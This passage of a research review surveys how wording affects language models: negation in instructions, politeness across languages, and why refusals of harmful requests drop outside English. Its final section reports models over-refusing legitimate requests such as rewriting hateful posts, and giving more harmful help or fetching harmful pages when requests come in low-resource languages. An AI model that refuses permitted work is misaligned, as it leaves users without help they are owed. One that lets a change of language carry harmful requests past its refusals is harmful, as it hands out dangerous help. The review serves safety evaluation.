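| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The 0.80 means that the small models disagreed with "He should not rob the store" 80% of the time, which Elkins and Chun counted as endorsing robbery. But disagreeing with a prohibition (□¬p) implies only that robbery is permitted (◇p), not that the repairman ought to do it, so the 0.80 is not the rate at which the models recommended robbery.

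A more ordinary explanation is that these models disagree with most things. They rejected "should" 71% of the time and "should not" 80% of the time. A model that always answered "disagree" would score 0 on the first row and 1.00 on the second, even though its answers had nothing to do with robbery. The 0.97 is even weaker evidence, because the last proposal also involves giving up on the daughter, which is natural to reject.

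Elkins and Chun's *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a related audit of 16 models, addresses some of these problems. Human coders read 198 of the answers. Of the 102 that the automatic scoring counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the model's written reasons opposed the action. Only one of the 198 answers called the action permissible but not required, so the models rarely drew that logical distinction. They mostly gave a verdict that didn't match their own reasoning.

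The commercial models in both audits date from around the end of 2025 and were much steadier. In the second audit, adding "not" raised the US models' rate from 0.25 to 0.34 and lowered the Chinese models' rate from 0.37 to 0.21. Reasoning before answering seems to make models steadier. The gap between Grok 4.1's most and least favourable wordings was 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without. All of these tests asked for an opinion about somebody else's conduct, and Elkins and Chun say it is an open question whether the results extend to instructions.

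### Is the negative to blame?

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested instructions by asking models for short answers of an exact length, with the same limit expressed in six ways. Each of the 100 tasks had a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. These are the average results for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with each wording shown for an eight-word target.

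| Instruction | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |

The plain ban scored about ten points lower than the plain request. Trouble with "not" doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the wording in the first row has two negatives and did as well as the request.

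Comparing two positive sentences suggests that negation matters even less. With nine of the models, "Answer using exactly eight words" scored 54.9%, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight" scored 36.7%, barely above the worst "avoid" sentence at 33.8%. Putting the number at the end of a longer sentence lowered the score almost as much as forbidding every other number. The pattern also reversed when the task was to produce data in a strict format, with "avoid" wording scoring 20.6% and positive wording 13.1%.

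In another of their tests, models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Among six models, compliance fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". Most of the extra failures were answers that left the keyword out. In a slightly larger group of models, these rose from 22.8% with positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid". Some models seem to have read a ban on using the word the wrong number of times as a ban on the word itself, which is close to a scope error.

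Models from 2026 still fail on some negative instructions, but the size of the problem depends heavily on the sentence. Zhan and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may have lowered its scores. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Would a special "don't" help?

All of the tests so far were in English, which uses the same negative in prohibitions and statements. A Mandarin prohibition with *bié* might be easier for models to follow, because *bié* immediately marks the sentence as a negative command. A brief search found no study comparing how well models follow prohibitions in different languages or with different prohibitive markers, so this is only a hypothesis.

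The closest English evidence concerns negation in questions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". The models were right 52.3% of the time when the question contained a negative word such as "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 33.6% of the time when it contained "not correct" or "not valid" instead. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

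This apparently large advantage for a dedicated negative word may come from ambiguity, because "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" can also invite someone to agree. A model that answers "Yes" may have understood the question just as an English speaker would. Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity, and "Is it not probable that…?", which also contains "not", did about as well as the versions with "incorrect" and "false". The result is therefore weak evidence about bans, since "Don't mention the price" isn't ambiguous in that way.

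The marker may make little difference. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that six open models represent negation similarly in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The researchers could add or remove a negative in one language using a pattern of activity from another. If models convert *bù* and "not" into the same internal signal, they may well do the same with *bié*. Van der Auwera's false starts are a problem of recognising a command, but in many of Rana's failures the ban had already lowered the word's probability and the model still used it, so a clearer "don't" might not help. The character for *bié* also appears in the words for "other people" and "especially", so it doesn't always mark a command.

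Comparing Mandarin with English wouldn't answer the question, because the languages differ in many other ways. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers seven languages, including Mandarin, but it tests whether models can match negative captions to pictures, not whether they recognize prohibitions.

Vietnamese would allow a better test, because written instructions can use either the special negative or the ordinary one. To tell a chatbot not to mention the price, a developer can write either *Đừng nhắc đến giá* or *Không nhắc đến giá*, which differ only in the first word. *Không* sounds more like a public notice, so native speakers would first have to rate how binding each version is. The test should also include bans on things the model is very likely to say and on things it is unlikely to say, since this made a large difference in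 English. If several models followed *đừng* more often than *không* at the same rated strength, across many verbs, the special negative would probably be the reason.

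## Does politeness change what a model does, and does the effect depend on the language?

The Vietnamese test would change only one word of the instruction. Researchers who study politeness usually change much more, because a polite prompt tends to be longer than a rude one, is often a question instead of a command, and may be less strict. They also measure different outcomes, such as how accurate the answer is, how long it is, or how closely it follows the prompt's restrictions. Any of these can change without the others.

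### The first cross-lingual test

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, ran the first multilingual test of this kind. They wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, from "Could you please…?" down to an insult and a threat, and native speakers ranked them. The average rankings ran from 7.7 to 1.2 in Japanese and from 7.2 to 1.1 in Chinese, but only from 6.8 to 2.0 in English, where speakers often disagreed about the order.

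The models are long out of date. The table gives their scores on multiple-choice exam questions. The Chinese scores have a maximum below 100, so they can't be compared with the others.

| Model | Language | Politest | Plain instruction (level 4) | Rudest | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | English | 75.8 | 79.1 | 76.5 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | Chinese | 29.7 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | Japanese | 72.0 | 73.6 | 71.2 | 4 |
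| GPT-3.5 | English | 60.0 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Chinese | 20.9 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Japanese | 50.0 | 50.5 | 44.8 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | English | 55.1 | 51.7 | 28.4 | 7 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the best level of politeness depends on the language. GPT-3.5's results fit that conclusion, but GPT-4 did best in all three languages at level 4, a plain instruction without "please" or its equivalent.

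Llama 2's sharp drop with the rudest prompt may come mostly from refusals rather than a reduced ability to answer. It tended to refuse when insulted in another task, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer on the exam questions. The version of Llama 2 without the later stages of training fell only from 54.7 to 51.2, so those stages seem to have caused most of the drop.

Yin and colleagues also asked the models to summarise news articles in two or three sentences, using prompts that differed in strictness as well as politeness. The politest English version said "You don't need to write longer than that", which makes extra length optional, while level 4 said "Don't write longer than that", which forbids it. The Chinese and Japanese prompts make the same switch. GPT-4's English summaries averaged 68 words with the first wording and 59 with the second. The researchers suggest that models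 associate polite language with longer texts, but GPT-4 may simply have responded to the difference between "needn't" and "mustn't". The researchers counted words or characters, not sentences, so the results don't show how often the models kept to the limit.

In the last task, models rated pairs of sentences that differed only in a word such as "old" or "young", and rating the two differently counted as bias. GPT-4 rated 5–10% of the Chinese age pairs differently at the seven politer levels and 31% at the rudest. Its gender bias in Japanese rose from 17–20% to 32%, but there was no such jump in English. These results suggest that the effect depends on the language, but differences in the test materials could also explain them. The rudest Chinese prompt told the model it was dead if it added anything to its answer, while the English one said only "you know what will happen". The sentence pairs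 also differed between languages.

### Later tests of accuracy

Later tests in English gave conflicting results on whether rudeness helps. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), ChatGPT-4o answered 50 questions more accurately when the prompts were rude. The rudest wording began "You poor creature", a milder insult than the "scum bag" that Yin and colleagues used. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but most of the differences were small, and none of those for Gemini 2.0 Flash was statistically significant. A different paper, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found that the best tone varied among four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with threatening prompts, possibly because the threat made it reason for longer.

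Repeating the same questions gives a better idea of how small the effect on accuracy is. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs of 570 questions with GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 88.7% with polite prompts and 89.0% with rude ones, and the ranges of the ten runs overlapped almost completely. The difference was clearer in a separate comparison of length, which averaged 1,366 tokens for polite prompts and 1,199 for rude ones.

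### English, Hindi and Spanish

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study across languages, *No Universal Courtesy*. They built PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, with 100 prompts per language in each of five categories based partly on Brown and Levinson's theory. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, answered each prompt three times: with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one. This produced 22,500 answers. Software scored each answer from 0 to 1 on eight measures, and the average was the answer's quality score.

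Mehta and colleagues conclude that courteous or direct prompts work best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. The table shows the scores from their detailed results, averaged over the models and conversation histories. The last row gives the probability of differences at least this large if the category had no effect.

| Category | Example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
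|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand…?" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but…" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Mocking | "Seriously? You don't already know…?" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand…" | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Bare command | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| p-value | | 0.21 | 0.49 | <0.001 |

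The differences in English and Hindi are small enough to be due to chance. Mehta and colleagues also say that polite prompts improve answers by up to 11%, but that figure comes from comparing conversation histories. Llama 3 scored 0.639 in English after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one. The average gap between polite and rude histories in English across the five models was 0.03, which was statistically significant. History had no significant effect in Hindi or Spanish.

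Only the Spanish result could show that the effect of politeness depends on the language. Mehta and colleagues tested each language separately, which doesn't establish that the effect differs between them, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. Mocking prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones in Spanish and 0.002 lower in English, so the effect differs by about 0.07. If the averages are independent, as their own tests assume, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.11. Politeness therefore probably does affect the quality score differently in Spanish than in English.

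It is much less clear that the answers were better. About nine-tenths of the Spanish gap comes from one measure, "depth", which estimates the variety of topics in an answer from how widely its words spread out in a numerical representation of their meaning. Friendly Spanish prompts averaged 0.08 for depth and mocking ones 0.56. On the other seven measures combined, the gap is only about 0.01. Depth also varies greatly elsewhere. With friendly Hindi prompts, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.000 with no earlier conversation and 0.967 after a polite one on the same questions, a difference too large for any plausible change in its explanations to account for.

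The other measures are also weak for comparing languages, because the grammar and toxicity tools were trained on English and the readability formula was designed for it. On the toxicity measure, where 1 means completely harmless, answers without an earlier conversation averaged 0.94 in English and 0.50 in Hindi. This gap probably comes from the tool, since models are unlikely to become abusive when explaining topics like photosynthesis in Hindi. The reported scores also contain arithmetic errors. Gemini's score for friendly English prompts with no history appears as 0.606, but its eight components average 0.556. That error is larger than the difference between the best and worst categories in English.

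The prompts may also have asked for slightly different things. The paper prints 100 friendly English prompts and 20 deferential ones, and these cover the same topics in the same order. It gives only one example from each of the other English categories, but these all ask about quantum entanglement, which is some evidence that those categories match too. An exact match is less certain in Hindi and Spanish, because native speakers revised those prompts for naturalness.

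Mehta and colleagues explain the Spanish result by saying that Spanish speakers value assertive, expressive communication. But mocking someone is different from being direct, and if models had learned that preference, bare commands should have done well because they are the most direct prompts. They scored 0.53, barely above the deferential prompts.

### Longer answers to polite users

There is better evidence that politeness is linked to response length than to accuracy, but even in studies of length, the questions often change along with the tone. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* simulated 18,000 English conversations between a cook and an assistant, with a different language model playing each role. The cook had one of five styles, based partly on real conversations, and the assistant was one of three small open models. The table shows the average number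 of words the assistant wrote per recipe step.

| Cook's style | DeepSeek 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very efficient ("next") | 43 | 43 | 30 |
| Polite and engaged | 50 | 53 | 38 |
| Impolite | 66 | 63 | 44 |
| Very polite | 70 | 68 | 53 |
| Curious, with many questions | 77 | 70 | 58 |

All three models gave rude cooks longer replies than polite and engaged cooks, so length doesn't simply rise with politeness. The number of questions a cook asks probably matters more. Cooks could ask up to two questions about each step, and someone who asks twice will get more words than someone who types "next". Curious cooks got 63–89% more words than very efficient ones, but only 21–38% more separate facts. The researchers counted facts without checking whether they were true.

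Sato (2024), in *The Honorific Effect*, ran an early and very narrow test in Japanese. Sato asked six models to explain the conservation of momentum, 50 times for each of 14 forms of address. These ranged from no name, through the affectionate *-chan*, to *hakase* ("doctor") and a reverent title for a master of a traditional art. The request always ended in the ordinary polite *-te kudasai*, so only the form of address changed.

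Averaged over the models, the titles changed the length of the answers by between −3.7% (*-chan*) and +4.9% (*hakase*). When Sato used a name or title, GPT-3.5's answers were about 9% longer and GPT-4's were about 9% shorter. Sato also counted physics terms in the answers, which indicates what they covered but not whether they were right. The experiment used only one question and did not change the verb, so it provides little evidence about Japanese honorifics in general.

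### Politeness between agents

Businesses increasingly have language models work together, so one model's tone could influence another's decisions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested this in Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves and vote them out. Copies of one DeepSeek model played all seven roles in English. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day, rewrote one player's remarks and replayed the day. They made the player's English plainer or more elaborate in one experiment, and blunt or friendly in another. For example, "Vote to execute P2 today" became "let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2 today".

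The rewrites had almost no effect. Over 30 games and 4,335 replays, neither change affected how much the other players trusted the speaker. With politeness, the share of votes that differed from the original game changed by less than two percentage points, and an effect of more than about three points is unlikely. With either plainer or more elaborate English, that share was about four points higher than with a neutral paraphrase, but with so many comparisons this could be chance.

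Li and colleagues also replayed each day without rewriting anything, and 14–16% of the votes changed anyway. Without these controls, they could easily have mistaken random variation for an effect of politeness.

They left out deferential wording because it works mainly through hedging, which also makes the speaker sound less committed. They left out hints for a similar reason. Two researchers checked 13 remarks rewritten as hints and agreed that only one had kept its meaning. Yin and colleagues didn't separate politeness from strictness, which makes their results on length harder to interpret.

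### Which outcome did each study measure?

| Study | Accuracy | Style or length | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Yes | Length | No, though they noted some refusals |
| Mehta and colleagues | No | Yes | No, though one score estimates relevance to the prompt |
| *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* | No | Length and number of facts | No |
| Sato | No | Yes | No |
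| Li and colleagues | No | No | No, but they measured changes in votes and trust |

None of the studies in the table measured how often models followed the same instruction at different levels of politeness, so they can't show whether models comply more often when a Korean or Hindi speaker asks politely. The closest English evidence is from Geng and colleagues, who found that appeals to reciprocity made models more likely to follow an instruction. But such appeals give the model a reason to comply, which a polite verb ending doesn't.

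### Why might politeness matter?

Yin and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human conversations the social convention of helping people who ask nicely. If so, a model's behaviour should follow native speakers' ratings of politeness across many wordings. It should also depend on who is asking, since a casual verb ending is normal from a company president but may be rude from a new trainee. The Werewolf results count slightly against this explanation. Li and colleagues had some players speak in a friendly way only to players they trusted, and others only to players they distrusted, and neither pattern changed how the listeners voted.

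Models may instead respond to the kind of text a wording usually appears in. A courteous question on a forum often gets a long explanation, while an exam question gets a short answer. This would explain why style and length change more than accuracy. It also fits *It's How You Ask* (2026), which found that prompts with hedges and tag questions ("isn't it?") drew simpler and less formal answers. If so, the best wording would depend on the task as well as the language.

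Yin and colleagues' Japanese prompts offer a partial test, because level 3 used *kotaeyo* ("answer"), a blunt command that is standard in written exams. They report that Swallow, a Japanese model, did especially well with this command, and suggest that the command's use in exams may be the reason. But Swallow's overall score at level 3 was 38.5, slightly below its scores at levels 2, 5, 6 and 7. GPT-4 didn't do best at level 3 either.

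The most mundane explanation is that models are sensitive to any change of wording. If so, performance should differ as much between two equally polite prompts as between a polite prompt and a rude one, and the best wording should vary unpredictably between models. In the first study, GPT-4's lowest English exam score came at level 3, not with the insult. The level 3 prompt told the model to "follow the order and provide the number of the answer", where "order" could mean a command or a sequence. Yin and colleagues used one wording per level for each task, so they couldn't separate the effect of politeness from that of other features of the wording.

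Sensitivity to wording seems to best explain the effects on accuracy, because their direction keeps changing. The kind of text better explains the effects on length and style. Outright abuse may be a separate case, since Llama 2's collapse seems to come from the later stages of training. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may show weaker effects.

Korean would allow a much cleaner test. In *Se munjang-euro yoyakhae jwo* ("Summarise it in three sentences"), changing the casual *jwo* to *jwoyo* or *jusipsio* makes the request more polite without changing the limit. Researchers could count the sentences in each summary, then repeat the test with *yoyakhae* replaced by *ganchuryeo*, another way to say "summarise". If changing the ending had no more effect than changing the verb, ordinary sensitivity to wording would be enough to explain the result. If the ending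 had a larger effect, and that effect depended on whether the system prompt identified the user as the president or a trainee, the model would seem to have learned something about Korean politeness norms.

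## Why do models refuse harmful requests less often in some languages?

The politeness studies mostly used requests that a model should fulfil, rather than harmful ones that it should refuse. Many models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English. The refusal gap, which is the difference in refusal rate between two languages on the same harmful requests, can exceed 90 percentage points for a small model in a language with little training text. Most of the gap in such cases comes from garbled answers, but some commercial models do give more harmful help outside English. Little evidence so far suggests that grammar is the reason.

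### How large is the gap?

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) measured one of the largest gaps, between English and Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, translated 100 harmful requests from two public English test sets and gave both versions to four small open models. The system prompt was in English for both versions and told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear answers, and Dahir labelled the 34 it declined to judge. The table gives the number of answers out of 100.

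| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 out of 400 in English to 97 in Somali, while harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30. Llama's refusal rate was 93 points lower in Somali than in English, but most of its Somali answers were off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Aya gave 17 harmful answers in English and fewer in Somali. Dahir reread the 30 harmful Somali answers and found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. The others were short, badly garbled or mostly technical text.

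Three of the models ran in a compressed form, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English. The English requests may also have been in the models' training data, because the test sets are public.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined a different decision, whether to use a tool to fetch a web page that would help with a harmful request. The researchers tested ten models, including four commercial ones from 2025, on 296 harmful requests, each with a link to such a page. They translated the requests into six languages but kept the pages and the system prompt in English. The system prompt told the model to check that a request was appropriate and safe before using the tool.

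The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and, on average, for 67.4% of the translated ones. Every model's average rose.

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Two larger open models | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Four commercial models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |

The gap isn't inevitable. Gemma 4 31B, one of the two larger open models, stayed within six points of its English rate in every language except Chinese.

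To check whether the models were using the tool more for all requests, Nawal and colleagues also gave eight of them harmless requests to summarise a page. The commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, their rate was 39.1% in English and 73.3% in Igbo, so they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

A model can still refuse after fetching and reading a page, so fetching alone is not harmful help. But the commercial models also fetched the page and then gave a harmful answer more often in the other languages, in 28.2% to 55.3% of cases, compared with 17.7% in English. Unlike the Somali results, these figures show a substantial increase in harmful help.

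A third comparison found almost no gap on average. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, wrote 768 requests and had them translated into seven languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Most of the requests ask for help gaining power or reducing somebody else's, such as an employee wanting a promotion that would displace the boss. The rest don't shift power, but models tend to refuse them for other reasons. The language comparison covers 22 models and excludes two that produced unusable Swahili. For each type of request, the average refusal rates in the eight languages were within five percentage points of one another.

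Refusal rates within each model differed more clearly between languages than that average suggests. The odds ratio between a model's most-refused and least-refused languages was about 1.5 to 2 times as large as chance alone would produce. But the languages refused more often were mostly different for each model, so the biases cancelled out in the average. English had the second-lowest refusal rate for requests to gain power at nobody's expense, but tied with Hindi for the highest rate for requests that don't shift power.

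These results don't contradict the other two studies. The power requests are borderline and specify no harmful or illegal means, and most of the eight languages have plenty of training text. Martorell and colleagues also counted an answer that failed to engage with the request as a refusal, while Dahir counted such answers as unclear. A garbled answer in Swahili would raise the refusal rate under Martorell's method but lower it under Dahir's.

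### When models refuse more outside English

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, measured refusals of harmful requests and false refusals (refusals of legitimate requests), using the same items in English and 11 other languages. One of their test sets mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound alarming.

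Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe requests at a fairly stable rate across languages, but its false refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others.

The Turkish results for Qwen are especially useful for understanding the problem:

| Qwen2.5 7B | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unsafe requests | 81.5% | 75.1% |
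| Refused safe requests | 6.4% | 20.6% |

In Turkish, Qwen refused fewer of the requests it should have refused and more of those it should have answered. A change in caution alone would have moved both figures in the same direction, so Qwen seems to have become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, much as the commercial models did with Igbo.

Models can also refuse harmful requests more often in a language other than English. When the requests were deliberately disguised, both models refused much more often in Bengali than in English. Qwen refused 18.9% of them in English and 60.0% in Bengali. Translation may have removed the disguises. A language model judged all these answers, and both tested models are small and old, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

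In a follow-up test, Dahir gave Aya 50 harmless requests in Somali. Aya refused 34% of them, although it had refused only 5% of the harmful ones. Dahir labelled the harmless set by hand and Claude labelled most of the harmful set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, Aya's refusals in Somali seem to have had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

False refusals can block useful work. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language, which a moderator might reasonably want. In the non-English part of the study, Spanish had the highest rate of false refusals, at over 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and Chinese had the lowest, at 0.44% for GPT-4o mini.

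The posts in each language came from a different collection, so the refusal rates don't show that the models are more cautious in Spanish. Even within English, one Mistral model refused 16.9% of the posts in one collection and 26.4% in another. The topics may also matter, since posts about politics were overrepresented among the false refusals in Spanish, French, Chinese and Korean. Im and colleagues suggest that the rate in Chinese may be low because the models fail to notice the abuse. They also counted an answer as a refusal if it did the task but added a moral lecture, which raises all the rates.

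### A harmless answer is not always a refusal

Many safety tests record only whether an answer is harmful. This works fairly well in English, where a capable model that gives a harmless answer has usually refused. In a language the model knows poorly, it may have tried to help and failed.

Nawal and colleagues checked how often this happens. They gave the models English requests with translated web pages and told them to answer in the language of the page. An automated judge then sorted into categories a sample of the answers that the first judge had labelled as not harmful. One category, language deflection, covers answers in which the model declines because of difficulties with the language. The table gives the results for the four small open models.

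| Language of the answer | Genuine refusal | Language deflection or failed answer | At least partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Hindi | 40.0% | 51.5% | 8.5% |
| Igbo and Swahili | 17.9% | 79.2% | 2.9% |

The Chinese and Hindi row is based on 200 answers. More than half of the answers that would have counted as safe were not refusals, even though both languages are widely spoken and have a lot of text online. The commercial models did much better, with genuine refusals making up 77% to 91% of their harmless answers in each of the four languages.

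The categories are not always easy to separate, since a vague answer might be a failed attempt at the task or a deliberate way to avoid it. If vague answers don't count as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5%. Nobody checked the audit's labels by hand, so these figures are rough.

Counting failed answers separately from refusals can change whether a drop in harmful answers is interpreted as an improvement in safety. When the researchers translated the requests, the share of harmful answers from the small models fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the four languages with the least text. This happened because the models were less able to help. Failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, while refusals stayed at about 25%.

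### Why refusals are hard to recognise

Refusals can be hard to identify because models word them in many ways. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the answers of 16 models to 200 harmful English prompts. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and the other 10% only implied that the model had declined. Most refusals gave a moral or legal reason, 23% gave no reason and 6% cited the model's own rules. In 39% of refusals, the model provided some safer information instead, which a careless judge could mistake for compliance.

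The wording of refusals also changes over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A program that detected refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would miss almost all of the newer models' refusals.

Li and colleagues studied only English, but the problem is probably worse across languages. A translated list of English refusal phrases would miss many ordinary ways of saying no. A Japanese speaker can decline with *Sore wa chotto muzukashii desu*, literally "That's a little difficult". If an evaluator translates this into English before judging it, the refusal looks like a comment on the task.

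Refusals can also be hard to identify because the same words can express inability or unwillingness. English "I can't write that" may mean that the speaker is unable to write it or refuses to. Mandarin *Wǒ bú huì xiě zhège* can mean "I don't know how to write this" or "I won't write this". Only unwillingness counts as refusal, so a judge has to work out from the rest of the answer whether the model lacked the skill or declined the task.

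Several groups translate answers into English before judging whether they are harmful, and translation can change the verdict. For the languages with less text, Nawal and colleagues compared a judge's labels for the original answers with its labels for English translations. The labels matched for between 72.4% and 94.7% of the answers, depending on the language and experiment.

### Is there too little safety training?

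Models may refuse less often in some languages because developers do most of their safety training in English, so the models see few examples of refusals in other languages. Outsiders cannot test this directly without knowing how many safety examples developers used in each language, so researchers have looked for signs of it inside the models.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of open models in 14 languages. For each language, the difference between the average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones gave a pattern associated with refusing. These patterns were nearly the same across languages where the models refused reliably, even ones as different as German, Thai and Chinese.

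This suggests that a model doesn't have to learn refusal separately in each language. Safety training in English can carry over to another language if the model recognises harmful requests in it. Recognition seems to be the weak point. Wang and colleagues measured how clearly harmful and harmless requests separated inside each model, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.24 in Thai and 0.23 in Chinese. The harmful requests the models failed to refuse lay between the harmful and harmless groups.

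Gemma 2 9B fits this account well. Its scores were much closer together, at 0.31 in English and about 0.28 in those three languages. It refused more reliably outside English than the other two models. It also had the smallest gap in the Somali test.

Yoruba fits this explanation less well. Llama's separation score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet it refused nearly all the harmful requests in German and only a small minority in Yoruba, so the score can't be the whole explanation. The scoring tool also classed every answer as either a refusal or compliance, so some of the apparent compliance in Yoruba may have been garbled text, like Llama's Somali output.

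Yoruba was also the only language in that study with very little text available for training. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The Belarusian pattern was close to the English one, but the patterns for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differed from it. Harmful and harmless requests separated best in English, less well in Belarusian and poorly in the other three languages. The model refused most harmful requests in English and Belarusian but only a minority in the other three.

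The shared pattern therefore seems to exist only in languages the model has learned well enough. Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian, which has far more text. Ivanova checked the machine translations as a non-native speaker, relying on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, so some errors may remain.

Limited safety training in some languages could explain these findings, but they don't show that it is the cause. A language with few safety examples usually has little training text of any kind, so a model may fail to recognise harm in Bashkir because it was trained on few Bashkir refusals or because it doesn't understand Bashkir.

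### Do models fail to understand the request?

Nawal and colleagues tested comprehension separately by asking the models to summarise the goal of each request in English. The small open models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but between 10.0% and 48.4% of requests in the four languages with the least text. The larger and commercial models identified between 60.1% and 94.7% in those languages.

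Poor comprehension clearly affects the small models. The researchers matched each comprehension result with the model's answer to the same request, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The table shows the share of small models' answers that were harmful after the model had fetched the page.

| | Same requests in English | Four languages with the least text |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model understood in translation | 67.9% | 71.0% |
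| Requests the model misunderstood in translation | 63.8% | 53.7% |

The rate of harmful answers stayed roughly level when the models understood the translated request and fell when they didn't. Poor comprehension therefore explains why small models give so many useless answers, and it also makes them give fewer harmful ones. It may also explain why they fetched more pages, since a model that doesn't understand the request could open the link to find out what the user wants.

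Misunderstanding requests in other languages doesn't explain the results for the commercial models nearly as well. In the experiment on the language of the answer, the request was always in English. The page was in another language, and the researchers required an answer either in English or in that language. Among requests for which the commercial models fetched the page both times, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4% when the answer had to be in the other language. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

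The increase was mainly in Chinese and Hindi, which the models know better than Igbo and Swahili. Limited safety training is a more plausible explanation, because a model whose refusal training was mostly in English may be less likely to refuse when writing in another language. The grammar of the request can't explain the increase, because the request didn't change.

So the two explanations probably apply to different models. The small models often don't understand the request, while the commercial ones usually do and still refuse less often. Neither explanation accounts for every result. Training data, model size and script also vary together in these comparisons.

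### Could grammar be responsible?

In the available figures, some closely related languages have very different refusal rates, which suggests that the way a language forms commands does not have a large effect on refusals. Tajik and Persian are largely mutually intelligible and have very similar grammar, although Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet. In the test by Al Sahili and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B refused 86% of one set of harmful requests in Persian. The larger Qwen2.5 14B refused only a small minority of the Tajik requests that Ivanova used. Refusals differed similarly between two Turkic languages, at 83% of requests in Turkish and only a small minority in Bashkir.

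The two studies used different requests, model sizes and judges, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But the grammars of Persian and Tajik differ far too little to explain them. The amount of training text is a much more likely cause.

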